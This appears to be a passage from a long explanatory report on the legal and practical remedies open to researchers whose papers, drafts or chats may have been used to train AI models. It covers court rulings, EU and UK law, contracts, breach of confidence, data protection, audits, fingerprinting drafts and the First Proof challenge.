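The Ross ruling was the first by an American appeals court on AI training, but Ross's system didn't generate text, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The court is in Philadelphia, and its rulings don't bind the courts in California and New York that are hearing most of the cases against AI companies. Lawyers expect those cases to test the ruling's reasoning very soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The main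 question was still open in early November, Williams (2026) reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. In May 2025, the US Copyright Office said that some training may be fair use and some may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*.

### What the rulings mean for research papers

All three cases involved novels, general non-fiction or legal summaries, so their effect on research papers is partly guesswork. Several things suggest that researchers would have a harder time than novelists.

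Courts protect factual works, including research papers, less strongly than fiction. Chhabria's argument about flooded markets also fits people who live off sales better than it fits researchers. A chemist who wrote a textbook might show that students now ask a chatbot instead of buying the book, but a researcher who publishes a paper on enzymes earns nothing from sales, so any lost income would be her publisher's. Chhabria wrote that copyright exists to preserve the incentive to create "artistic and scientific works", but a scientist's main incentive is credit, which copyright does little to protect.

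Copyright protects the writing in a work but not the argument it makes. Alsup found that Anthropic valued the authors' books most for their good writing, but an AI company that wants a mathematician's paper is more likely to want its argument.

Publishers may have a better case than authors. Alsup and Chhabria agreed that writers can't count lost fees for training licences as harm to their market. According to the law firm Kilpatrick, Alsup thought such a market might develop, but that the Copyright Act didn't entitle authors to it. In 1994, though, an appeals court in New York ruled that researchers at the oil company Texaco had not made fair use of journal articles when they photocopied them for their personal files, partly because publishers already had a working system for selling permission to copy. Academic publishers now sell AI licences worth tens of millions of dollars a year, so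 a journal publisher could argue that training without a licence costs it money. Nobody knows whether that argument would succeed, and the author would see little of the money if it did.

The Ross case might help people who write abstracts and reviews. A company that copied thousands of expert reviews from a mathematics database to train a competing search tool would be doing much the same as Ross. But the ruling worries some supporters of open research. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), thinks the court got the merger doctrine wrong. If a legal rule can be stated clearly in only a few ways, whoever owns the copyright in a summary comes close to owning the rule, and the same is true of a one-sentence statement of a theorem.

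### The Anthropic settlement

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over its pirated library. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each deliberately infringed work, so even a company with billions of dollars had a strong reason to settle. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Another judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave the deal final approval on 20 July 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*.

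The judge overruled all 53 objections to the settlement, Pawlak reports in *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (2026), a post on the blog of an association for academic authors. Several people have since appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

The settlement list has 482,460 eligible books, and by April 2026 authors and publishers had claimed 440,490 of them, or 91.3%, according to Silicon Canals. The fund comes to about $3,100 per listed book, and the usual estimate is $3,000 per book before costs. Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027.

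Academic authors do less well than these figures suggest. The settlement covers books but not journal articles. A book qualifies only if somebody registered it with the US Copyright Office in time, and many academic presses outside the United States don't register their books. For trade and university press books, the standard arrangement splits the money equally between author and publisher, so the author of an eligible monograph might get about $1,500. Textbooks and other educational works have no standard split, so the contract between author and publisher matters more. A scholar who signed away a book chapter without any right to royalties may get nothing.

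Because the parties settled, the deal sets no precedent for other companies, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement*. It also pays authors for Anthropic's downloading of pirated books, not for training on them, though piracy has little to do with what most of them object to. Under Alsup's ruling, a company can buy a second-hand copy of the same monograph for $20, scan it and train on it without paying the author anything.

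### Europe's exceptions and the right to opt out

The European Union has written its copyright exceptions into law in advance. Its 2019 Copyright Directive has two for text and data mining, the use of software to analyse large amounts of material.

Article 3 allows universities, other research organisations, libraries and museums to copy, for scientific research, anything they can lawfully access. Neither publishers nor authors can opt out. Article 4 allows everyone else, including AI companies, to copy what they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has expressly reserved the right. For material on the web, the reservation should be in a form a computer can read.

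Authors may not expect that a nonprofit can collect their work under the research rule even if they have opted out. LAION, a German nonprofit, built a free list of nearly six billion pictures and their captions, which companies have used to train image generators. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued after LAION copied one of his pictures to check that it matched its caption. In 2024 a Hamburg court ruled for LAION under the research rule, although companies would benefit, and a higher court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in 2025. A company that later copies the pictures for itself must still respect opt-outs.

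The publisher often holds the rights to a journal article, so the author may not be able to opt out. An author who keeps her rights and puts a paper on her homepage can opt out if her website's software lets her do so in a form that crawlers recognise.

The exceptions also may not cover a model that memorises its training text. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known songs, and the court held that the model itself contained copies of them, which the mining exception didn't allow. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling. Most research papers appear on far fewer websites than popular lyrics do, so they would be much harder to extract from a model.

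### What AI companies have to publish

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting copyright, including opt-outs, and to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, as McDermott's *When mathematicians push back* explains. The EU's AI Office has been able to act on complaints since 2 August 2026.

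The European Commission published a form for the summary in July 2025. Companies have to name the main public datasets they used, say whether they licensed private data, and list the websites that supplied the most text. They also have to say whether they trained on users' conversations with the model, and whether they trained on data from their other products.

The summary is useful but rather general. A mathematician can learn from it that a company trained on chats, but not whether the company used hers or which version of her draft it used. Companies have until August 2027 to publish a summary for models that were already on sale before August 2025. The duty applies to models that a company puts on the market, so an internal model, such as the one that solved Navier–Stokes, may not need a summary until the company sells access to it. Buckmaster would therefore have learned little from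 the summary in September 2026, when he most wanted an answer.

### The United Kingdom

British law has allowed text and data mining for non-commercial research since 2014, and a publisher's contract can't take that right away from researchers who have lawful access. There is no similar exception for commercial training, so a company that trains a commercial model in Britain needs permission. In December 2024 the government proposed a commercial exception with an opt-out like the EU's. Musicians and writers campaigned against it, and in March 2026 the government reported that it no longer had a preferred option.

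Few large models are trained there, though. Getty Images, which sells photographs, sued the British company Stability AI over its image generator but dropped its main claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had happened in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's further argument that the model was itself an illegal copy, finding that it doesn't store the pictures it learned from. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal. She and the Munich court reached opposite conclusions a week apart, partly because the model in the Munich case could reproduce lyrics.

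### Private drafts and the contract

A researcher doesn't need an opt-out for a draft that nobody else has seen. The draft's main protection is what the company promised when the researcher opened the account.

Suppose a mathematician switches training off and the company trains on her draft anyway because of a software fault. The company has broken its promise, so she has a claim for breach of contract, but it may be worth little. OpenAI's terms for individual users outside Europe, in the version that took effect in December 2024, limited its liability to what the user had paid in the previous twelve months, or $100 if that was more. A subscriber who paid $20 a month could claim at most $240. American users also had to take most disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. European consumer law makes limits like these harder to enforce.

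If she left training on, she has no such claim, since the terms allow the use. Under the same terms, users own what they type, so she would own the copyright in her wording, but the company has permission to use it.

If a researcher uses a university account, the contract is between the university and the company, so she may have to persuade the university to enforce it.

### Breach of confidence

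The most promising claim for someone whose unpublished idea has been taken may be breach of confidence, because it protects ideas as well as wording. In English law, the information must be confidential, and the other side must have received it in circumstances that created a duty of confidence and then used it without permission.

In *Seager v Copydex* (1967), an inventor discussing one of his products with a company also told it about a carpet grip he had designed. The talks failed. The company later produced a very similar grip, honestly believing that its own staff had thought of it. The Court of Appeal held that the staff had unconsciously used his idea and that the company still owed him money.

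Mathematicians fear something close to this. A company whose model absorbed a private lemma might sincerely believe that the model had found it independently, but under *Seager* that belief wouldn't be a complete defence. No court seems to have applied the rule to AI training, and a judge might think that a model's weights are too different from an employee's memory for it to apply.

A researcher's account settings also affect her case. If she left the training setting on, the company will reply that she permitted the use. If she had switched it off, or used a university account, she has a much better argument that both sides expected confidentiality. She would still have to show that the idea came from her chat, and existing statistical tests are too weak to prove that on their own. However, a court can order the company to hand over records that outsiders cannot otherwise see.

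American law on the protection of ideas differs from state to state. In *Desny v. Wilder* (1956), a writer telephoned the film director Billy Wilder's office with an idea for a film and said he expected payment if Wilder used it. California's Supreme Court accepted that ideas are free, but held that someone who accepts an idea on those terms may have to pay for it. A ChatGPT user who has accepted OpenAI's standard terms has not set such a condition.

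### Trade secrets

Trade secret law also covers ideas, and it allows larger awards. To qualify, information must have economic value because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A biotechnology company's unpublished method easily meets the first condition. A lemma in pure mathematics may not, although a step towards a $1 million prize might.

Pasting a secret into an account that permits training could mean the second condition is no longer met, because the owner has given the secret to someone with no duty to protect it. The law also allows people to discover a trade secret independently or work it out from a product. If OpenAI's agents found a lemma without any help from a chat, that would not be misappropriation, even if a mathematician had kept the same lemma secret for ten years.

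### Data protection

European data protection law gives people rights over information about them, which usually includes their chats as long as the company can link them to an account. It can also include a person's own work. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, wanted to see his script from an exam he had failed. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that his answers were his personal data because they reflected his knowledge and way of thinking. The same reasoning could well apply to a physicist's half-finished calculation.

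A researcher in the EU can ask an AI company for a copy of her chats, object to training on them and ask the company to delete them. British law is very similar. In Europe, OpenAI relies on a "legitimate interest" in improving its models instead of asking for consent. If someone objects, it must stop training on their data unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

These rights end when the data becomes truly anonymous, even if it still contains a researcher's whole proof. Anonymizing the data therefore ends rights that might have helped her get credit.

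### Changing the terms later

In February 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, warned AI companies that it could be unfair or deceptive to loosen their data terms and tell users only through a quiet, retroactive change to a privacy policy. A month earlier, it had warned companies that sell access to models to keep their promises about customers' data, including promises not to train on it.

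The FTC acted on this principle in 2021, when it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled users about face recognition and kept the pictures of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those pictures and the models it had trained on users' photos. An AI company has much more to fear from this remedy than from a $240 claim, since a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

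Anthropic's 2025 change fits the FTC's warning fairly well, because the company asked users and left old chats alone unless users resumed them. But the FTC's warnings are non-binding guidance, and users can't sue under the FTC Act themselves, so a mathematician can only complain to the agency and hope it acts.

### The right to be named

Some countries give authors a legal right to credit, known as a moral right. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, requires its members to let authors claim authorship of their works even after they have sold the copyright. In France, an author can't sign this right away, and it never expires.

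Moral rights cover a work but not the ideas in it. A French mathematician can object if somebody reprints her paper without her name, and perhaps if a chatbot reproduces a page of it. Moral rights don't let her object if a model explains her argument in different words.

The right to be credited is weaker in Britain and the United States. British authors have to assert it, and it doesn't cover articles written for periodicals, which probably excludes most journal papers. In the United States, the federal right covers only certain works of visual art, so it doesn't apply to research papers.

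American authors have two partial substitutes. One is a ban on removing information such as an author's name from a work in order to hide or assist infringement. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* made this claim against Meta, but Chhabria dismissed it because he had already found Meta's copying to be fair use, as Sookman (2025) reports. Fair use is not infringement, so Meta had no infringement to hide.

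The other is an open licence that requires credit. Robert Jacobsen, a physicist at Berkeley, wrote free software for controlling model trains, and a company used it without the credit that his licence required. An appeals court held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that breaking such a condition can be copyright infringement. The same could apply to a company that trains AI on a paper under a Creative Commons Attribution licence without giving credit. But if the training is fair use, or if an EU exception covers it, the company doesn't need the licence and can ignore its condition.

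AI companies' proofs lack the same protection. Italy amended its copyright law in 2025 to require human intellectual work, as McDermott notes, and a US appeals court reached a similar conclusion that year. If an AI wrote a proof without human contribution, probably nobody owns the text. A mathematician could legally reprint it without asking OpenAI, though her colleagues would expect her to say where it came from.

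### Which claims fit which route

The table shows which claims a researcher might have if she suspects that a company trained an AI model on her work. The data protection column applies mainly in Europe.

| Route | Copyright | Contract | Confidence and trade secrets | Data protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and code from the web | Possible, but often the publisher's claim, and fair use or an EU exception may defeat it | Only through an open licence's conditions, if the company needed the licence | None, because the work is public | Covers her name and personal details, not her results |
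| Papers and books that publishers license | Usually none, because the publisher gave permission | Any royalties that her publishing contract promises | None | The same |
| Drafts, questions and code in AI assistants | Covers the wording, unless the terms allow the use | Good if the company broke its promise, but the sum may be small | Her best chance of protecting an idea, if training was off | Access, objection and deletion, until the data is anonymous |
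| Ratings and feedback | Weak, because the terms allow the use | Weak, for the same reason | Weak, for the same reason | As for drafts |
| Problems written by invitation or for pay | Usually none, if she signed over the rights | Strongest here: whatever she negotiated on use, pay and credit | Possible, if the contract makes the company keep the work private | Little beyond her personal details |

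## What would fair terms look like, and could anyone check them?

A researcher who negotiates her own contract is usually better protected than one who relies on copyright, but almost no one with a $20 OpenAI subscription negotiates its terms. Better standard terms would help far more people. Mathematicians, publishers and campaigners have proposed some, and AI companies already offer several of these to the customers they most want to attract.

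### Asking before training on chats

Companies could leave training off until the user agrees. OpenAI and Anthropic already do this for business and university accounts, and OpenAI does it in its programme for academics. This is rare for ordinary users. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King et al.) found that some of the six developers it studied didn't even let users opt out.

With opt-in, a company would keep about half as many chats if users behaved like the people in the organ donor experiment. It might manage without the rest. According to *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, OpenAI increasingly trains on synthetic data, including examples that its own models generate.

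A narrower version would protect only research. OpenAI's software has already sorted hundreds of thousands of scientists' messages by research activity, so similar software could keep research chats out of training unless the user opted in. It would miss some drafts, but fewer would be used for training than now.

Either version would also have to cover the feedback buttons, since a thumbs-down can release a whole conversation, but it would not have stopped the rumour that started OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes.

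### A promise not to compete

Some researchers might let a company train on their chats if it promised not to use the resulting model on the problems they discussed. No large AI company is known to have promised this.

Taken literally, the promise would be unworkable. Thousands of people have presumably asked ChatGPT to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, so OpenAI would have to avoid every famous problem. Anyone could also stop it from working on a new one by pasting that problem into a chat.

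A company could instead keep users' chats out of any model it uses for its own research, and train only its public products on them. If it uses chats only in post-training, the two models could share pretraining, which would save a lot of money. The research model might be slightly worse, and the company would have to plan the separation before training, because it can't take the chats out afterwards.

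Amazon's promise about its traders' sales data sets a similar limit. An independent trustee monitors it, and the European Commission can impose large fines if Amazon breaks it. Amazon can block some of its staff from the database that holds sales records, so those records are easier to separate than chats that have already changed a model's weights.

In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) made the stricter request that companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists can't use. It did so after more than 600 people answered its call for views. The group's nine members include Tim Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, and they set up an independent, unpaid group instead.

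Under that rule, Buckmaster and Alpöge could at least have used the same model as OpenAI, though they could not have run 10,000 copies of it. But companies want to know what a model can do before they release it, and hard mathematics is a good test. They can also ignore the request, because AGMAI has no decision-making power at any of them.

### Acknowledging help that nobody can trace

Mathematicians often thank colleagues for "helpful conversations" without saying which lemma came from whom. A company could similarly state in each paper whether the model was trained on users' chats and whether any of those chats might have been about the problem.

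The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* asks for nearly this. It tells mathematicians who can't attribute the ideas in an AI-assisted result properly to say so in the publication. OpenAI came close in September when it wrote that it couldn't rule out an influence from de-identified data, although it did so in an announcement responding to a dispute. A month earlier it had published a statement on its "responsibility to the mathematical community" that acknowledged concerns about attribution, according to Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*

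Such a sentence takes almost no effort to add, but if every paper carries it, readers will soon skip it, and nobody in particular will get any credit.

A company could do better by inviting claims from anyone who had discussed the problem with its assistant. Before or soon after publishing a major proof, it could ask them to send in the relevant chats and compare these with the proof's main steps. Some claimants would be mistaken and a few dishonest, so someone would have to pay specialists to review the claims. This seems affordable for a proof that cost millions of dollars to find.

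### Payment and collective licences

Radio stations pay a collecting society instead of negotiating with every songwriter. The society divides the money among its members, partly by counting what was played. An AI company could pay for papers in the same way. In April 2025 the Copyright Licensing Agency, which collects copying fees for British authors and publishers, announced that it was developing a collective licence for AI training.

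A collecting society can use radio playlists to decide which musicians to pay, but a trained model has no record of which papers helped with which answer. The society would have to divide the money equally, by length, or by estimated importance. Payment by length would disadvantage researchers who put brilliant ideas in short papers. Much of the money would go to publishers, because the society would be licensing copyright, which they often hold.

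No collecting society represents people's chats, but a company can offer users a discount for permission to train on them. OpenAI has given some API customers a daily allowance of free use if they share their prompts and the model's answers for training. Customers who accept can see what they get in return. But a doctoral student without a grant has more reason to accept than a professor whose university pays, so the people with the least secure jobs would be the most likely to give up their unpublished ideas.

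### Signals that software can read

A website owner can use a small file called robots.txt to tell OpenAI's crawler to stay away. This takes a few minutes, but it works only if OpenAI respects the file, and it doesn't keep out other companies' crawlers. A mathematician who posts on a preprint server doesn't control the server's file, and that file doesn't cover copies of her paper on other sites.

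Websites can use robots.txt to allow or block crawlers, but not to set conditions. In June 2025 Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the Attribution licence, proposed CC Signals to fill this gap. Whoever looks after a collection of material could attach a machine-readable request for something in return for its use. Every signal would include a request for credit. They could also ask the AI developer to support the collection, contribute to the wider commons, or keep the resulting AI system open.

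This suits researchers' customs quite well, since it allows use and asks for a return. But whoever looks after a collection is often not the author, so a library or preprint server might choose a signal for thousands of authors. The signals also rely mainly on goodwill where the law already allows training.

### A model on the researcher's own computer

A researcher can avoid the problem by downloading an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and running it locally, so her draft is never sent to an outside company. The Leiden Declaration suggests considering whether small-scale or non-proprietary tools would be enough for a task, and accepting some delay if they aren't.

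The hardware she would need depends on the model's size. Software can compress each weight to about half a byte, with some loss of quality. A model with 20 billion weights then takes up about 10 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop, while one with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes and needs a server that few people have at home. A university could buy and share such a server, and the Leiden Declaration calls on governments to pay for public computing.

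The best open-weight models are some months behind the best commercial ones, which matters a lot to someone stuck on a hard lemma. Users can also accidentally lose the protection of running a model locally. A researcher who uses the same open-weight model through its developer's website is sending her draft to a company, under that company's terms. Even a local assistant may reveal her idea in its search terms if it searches the web.

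Still, a local model is the only remedy here that doesn't require her to believe an AI company. All the others need someone to check the company's claims.

### What Thom and Woit want to see

The CyberSec Guru sets out four things that Andreas Thom wanted OpenAI to disclose when it denied using his chats.

| Disclosure | What it could settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The product and privacy settings on his account throughout the period | Whether OpenAI's terms let it train on each chat | Whether it did |
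| The datasets and model versions behind the proof | Whether his chats could have reached the model | Whether they made any difference |
| What "de-identified data derived from usage" means in practice | Whether OpenAI keeps whole arguments or only statistics | Whether his arguments were among them |
| A check of his account and of the logs from the runs that found the proof | Whether the model looked up his chats while it worked | Whether it had trained on them earlier |

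The first disclosure should be easy, because a company needs to know a user's settings to follow them. Interpreting those settings is harder. King and colleagues found that OpenAI governed chat data under at least six separate policies, so Thom would also need to know which policy applied when.

*My CCPA Dialog With OpenAI* (Breunig, 2023) recounts an attempt years earlier to get this kind of answer. In March 2023, a user asked OpenAI under California privacy law to disclose any personal data about him in its training datasets. OpenAI's support staff replied that they had excluded an "organization" from training. He had to explain that he wanted disclosure, not deletion, and that excluding data wasn't the same as deleting it. OpenAI was a much smaller company then and may handle such requests better now.

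Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, made a broader request the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement. In *A Modest Proposal* (Woit, 2026), he argued that anyone who proves a theorem with AI agents should describe how they did it, as experimental scientists describe their apparatus. For Navier–Stokes, he wanted to know which agents and training data OpenAI had used, what prompts it had given them, and when. Such descriptions would let others use the same methods, help settle priority, and show whether a proof came from typing "solve problem X" or needed human insight.

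His readers raised good objections. One pointed out that mathematicians have never had to document their inspiration. Another thought it unfair to demand more of an AI than of a human colleague. That comparison is limited, because a human's passing thoughts leave no record, while OpenAI's computers store the prompts and messages. Someone else complained that Alpöge had not published his prompts for earlier results with Claude. If so, the rule should apply to him as well.

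The prompts seem to be the easiest part. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts it had used, so it evidently didn't regard them as too secret for a rival's employee to see. It could publish them with their dates, which would help show whether somebody at the company had steered the agents towards the pair's method, though it would reveal nothing about training.

The agents' own messages are harder to publish usefully. The agents sent 2.7 million of them while working on Navier–Stokes and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the equivalent of nearly a million 100,000-word books. Nobody will read all of that, but specialists could search it for the point where a key idea first appeared.

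### Why a company might refuse

OpenAI has a reasonable privacy argument for not checking one person's chats. Its *EU privacy policy* promises to keep de-identified data in that form and, with limited exceptions, not to try to link it back to people. *Privacy designed with intelligence* adds that OpenAI does not index training data by person or link the data to identities. If this is right, its staff can't search for Thom's name to see which chats it used, and that protects most users.

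This reason is weaker than it looks, because Thom wants the check done and a search by content would need only his chats, not his name. The search might turn up other people's chats, but OpenAI already lets contractors read some of those. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes a ruling by Europe's top court that the company collecting the data must inform users.

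Another reason is that ChatGPT users send billions of messages a day, so OpenAI can't investigate every complaint from someone who once asked about a famous problem. It could reasonably limit checks to major results and to people with dated evidence of serious work on them.

The company may also want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic and Google could learn a lot about how to build a better model from a full list of its datasets. Such secrecy is common. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that AlphaProof had solved three competition problems, but the methods took more than a year to appear in a journal, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. Lawyers probably also worry that an honest "yes, we trained on it" would become evidence in court.

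Trade secrets and legal risk are much weaker reasons for refusing to show the records to one trusted person than for refusing to publish them.

### What an auditor could find out

Thom and OpenAI could agree on an auditor who, like an accountant, would see confidential material and publish only conclusions. Thom would hand over his chats and drafts. The auditor would check Thom's settings, list the datasets behind each version of the model, and have OpenAI's engineers search those datasets for passages close in meaning to Thom's. The engineers could report only dates and similarity scores, so the auditor wouldn't have to read strangers' conversations.

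This depends on a provenance record, which shows what data went into which version of a model. In the Navier–Stokes case, OpenAI switched its agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through, so the record would have to cover both versions. If either had learned from an older model's answers, the auditor would have to search the older model's data too.

If the search found nothing close to Thom's ideas in any of these datasets, most reasonable people would accept that his chats hadn't helped. If it found one of his private lemmas, he would have good grounds for demanding an acknowledgement. But the auditor still couldn't tell whether the model would have found the proof without that lemma unless the company retrained the model, which is expensive and which no company will do for every theorem. An audit of data also couldn't show what somebody had said over lunch. Peter Shor,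 known for his work on quantum computing, commented on Woit's post that he knew of a researcher who told a colleague elsewhere about a problem and a general approach. Soon afterwards, the colleague posted a paper with a similar result, and little could be done.

Regulators can investigate without the company's agreement. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada has examined specific versions of ChatGPT, and a report from the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia addressed whether OpenAI had obtained valid consent. Their job is to protect everyone's personal data, so they are unlikely to check whether one group theorist's lemma was used in training.

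### Fingerprinting a draft

An auditor would also need to know that Thom's drafts were genuine. Otherwise anyone could read OpenAI's proof, write a "draft" containing its main idea, and claim to have written it months earlier. Dated chats in the company's records would help, but a researcher can also protect herself without relying on the company.

She can publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. A toy version numbers the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26 and starts with 7. For each letter in turn, it multiplies the current number by 31, adds the letter's number and keeps only the last three digits. The word LEMMA gives 229, 104, 237, 360 and finally 161, while GEMMA ends at 556. Because the calculation discards digits, nobody can tell from 161 alone that the word was LEMMA.

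The toy is useless in practice because it has only 1,000 possible results, so a cheat could soon find another word that gives 161. A real method such as SHA-256 produces 64 characters and has about 10⁷⁷ possible results. It also scrambles the text much more thoroughly. The fingerprint of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, and with a full stop added it begins ef537f25.

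The most realistic way to cheat would be to prepare two different files with the same fingerprint and later reveal whichever was more convenient. Finding two such files with SHA-256 would take roughly 2¹²⁸ attempts. At 10²¹ attempts a second, about the combined speed of all the world's Bitcoin computers, that would take about 11 billion years.

A mathematician with an unpublished proof would do the following:

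1. Save the final draft as a file and add a line of random characters at the end.
2. Calculate the fingerprint with a free program, on her own computer.
3. Put the fingerprint somewhere with a date that she can't change later, such as a public timestamp service.
4. Keep exact copies of the file. Even opening it and saving it again may change the fingerprint.
5. If a dispute arises, show people the file, so that they can calculate the fingerprint and compare.

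The random line matters when the secret is short. If she fingerprinted only the sentence "The conjecture is false", a rival could guess that sentence, fingerprint it and see that the two fingerprints matched.

This costs nothing and reveals none of the proof. It shows that the file existed by that date, but not who wrote it, so she should put her name in the file. It also works badly for guesses, because someone could fingerprint both "the conjecture is true" and "the conjecture is false" on the same day and later reveal only the right one. A complete proof doesn't have this problem because nobody can produce one by guessing.

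Above all, a fingerprint doesn't show that anyone copied. Long before computers, the French Academy of Sciences kept sealed envelopes that could likewise prove when someone had an idea. Wolfgang Doeblin, a mathematician serving in the French army, sent it one in February 1940 and died that June. The Academy didn't open the envelope until 2000. He had anticipated part of the theory of random processes that Kiyosi Itô developed in Japan during the 1940s. The envelope proved that Doeblin had the ideas by 1940, but Itô couldn't have copied them from it because it was still sealed.

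Buckmaster and Alpöge could have fingerprinted their Euler proof on about 22 August, when they finished checking it in Lean. This would not have resolved any of their dispute with OpenAI, which has always accepted that they were first with that result.

Companies could use the same method on their provenance records. If OpenAI published a fingerprint of its list of training data when it finished each model, an auditor could later confirm that nobody had edited the list after a complaint. The fingerprint wouldn't show that the list was complete to begin with.

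### First Proof

In February 2026, 11 mathematicians, one of them a Fields medallist, used a similar idea to test AI in a project called First Proof. They chose ten lemmas from their own papers, which they hadn't yet released, and gave AI companies and anyone else a week to prove them. They encrypted and uploaded their own proofs so that nobody could read them until just before midnight on 13 February, as Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* describes.

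OpenAI's model seemed to get five problems right and Google DeepMind's six, though experts disagreed about one of Google's. Together they solved up to eight at least partially, according to Howlett (2026) in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. In the organisers' own tests, the best public models had proved only two, and outsiders added one more by combining several models.

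The encryption proved that the mathematicians had their proofs before the companies posted theirs, and it kept the companies from reading those proofs on the project's website. It couldn't show how the companies had got their answers. Their lead might have come from better unreleased models, better ways of combining models, or human help. Kolda, a member of the team, writes about the test in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*. The test's rules banned human mathematical input, and Google said there had been none, but outsiders had no way to check. The organisers had also tried the lemmas on public models beforehand, and encrypting the answers didn't protect the questions in those chats.

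For the second round, the organisers required companies to let them run any model that wasn't public. Otherwise, team member Mohammed Abouzaid said, "it's not clear what we're testing". Scientific American reported that only OpenAI and three academic groups accepted the stricter conditions. Google DeepMind, which had done slightly better in the first round, did not.

OpenAI deserves some credit for this, and its decision makes it harder to argue that outsiders can never examine an unreleased model. But running a model is much less intrusive than searching its training data. First Proof didn't need to search the training data because the lemmas were new and hardly anyone had seen them. That approach can't help Thom and Buckmaster, because they had been using OpenAI's products to discuss their problems for months.
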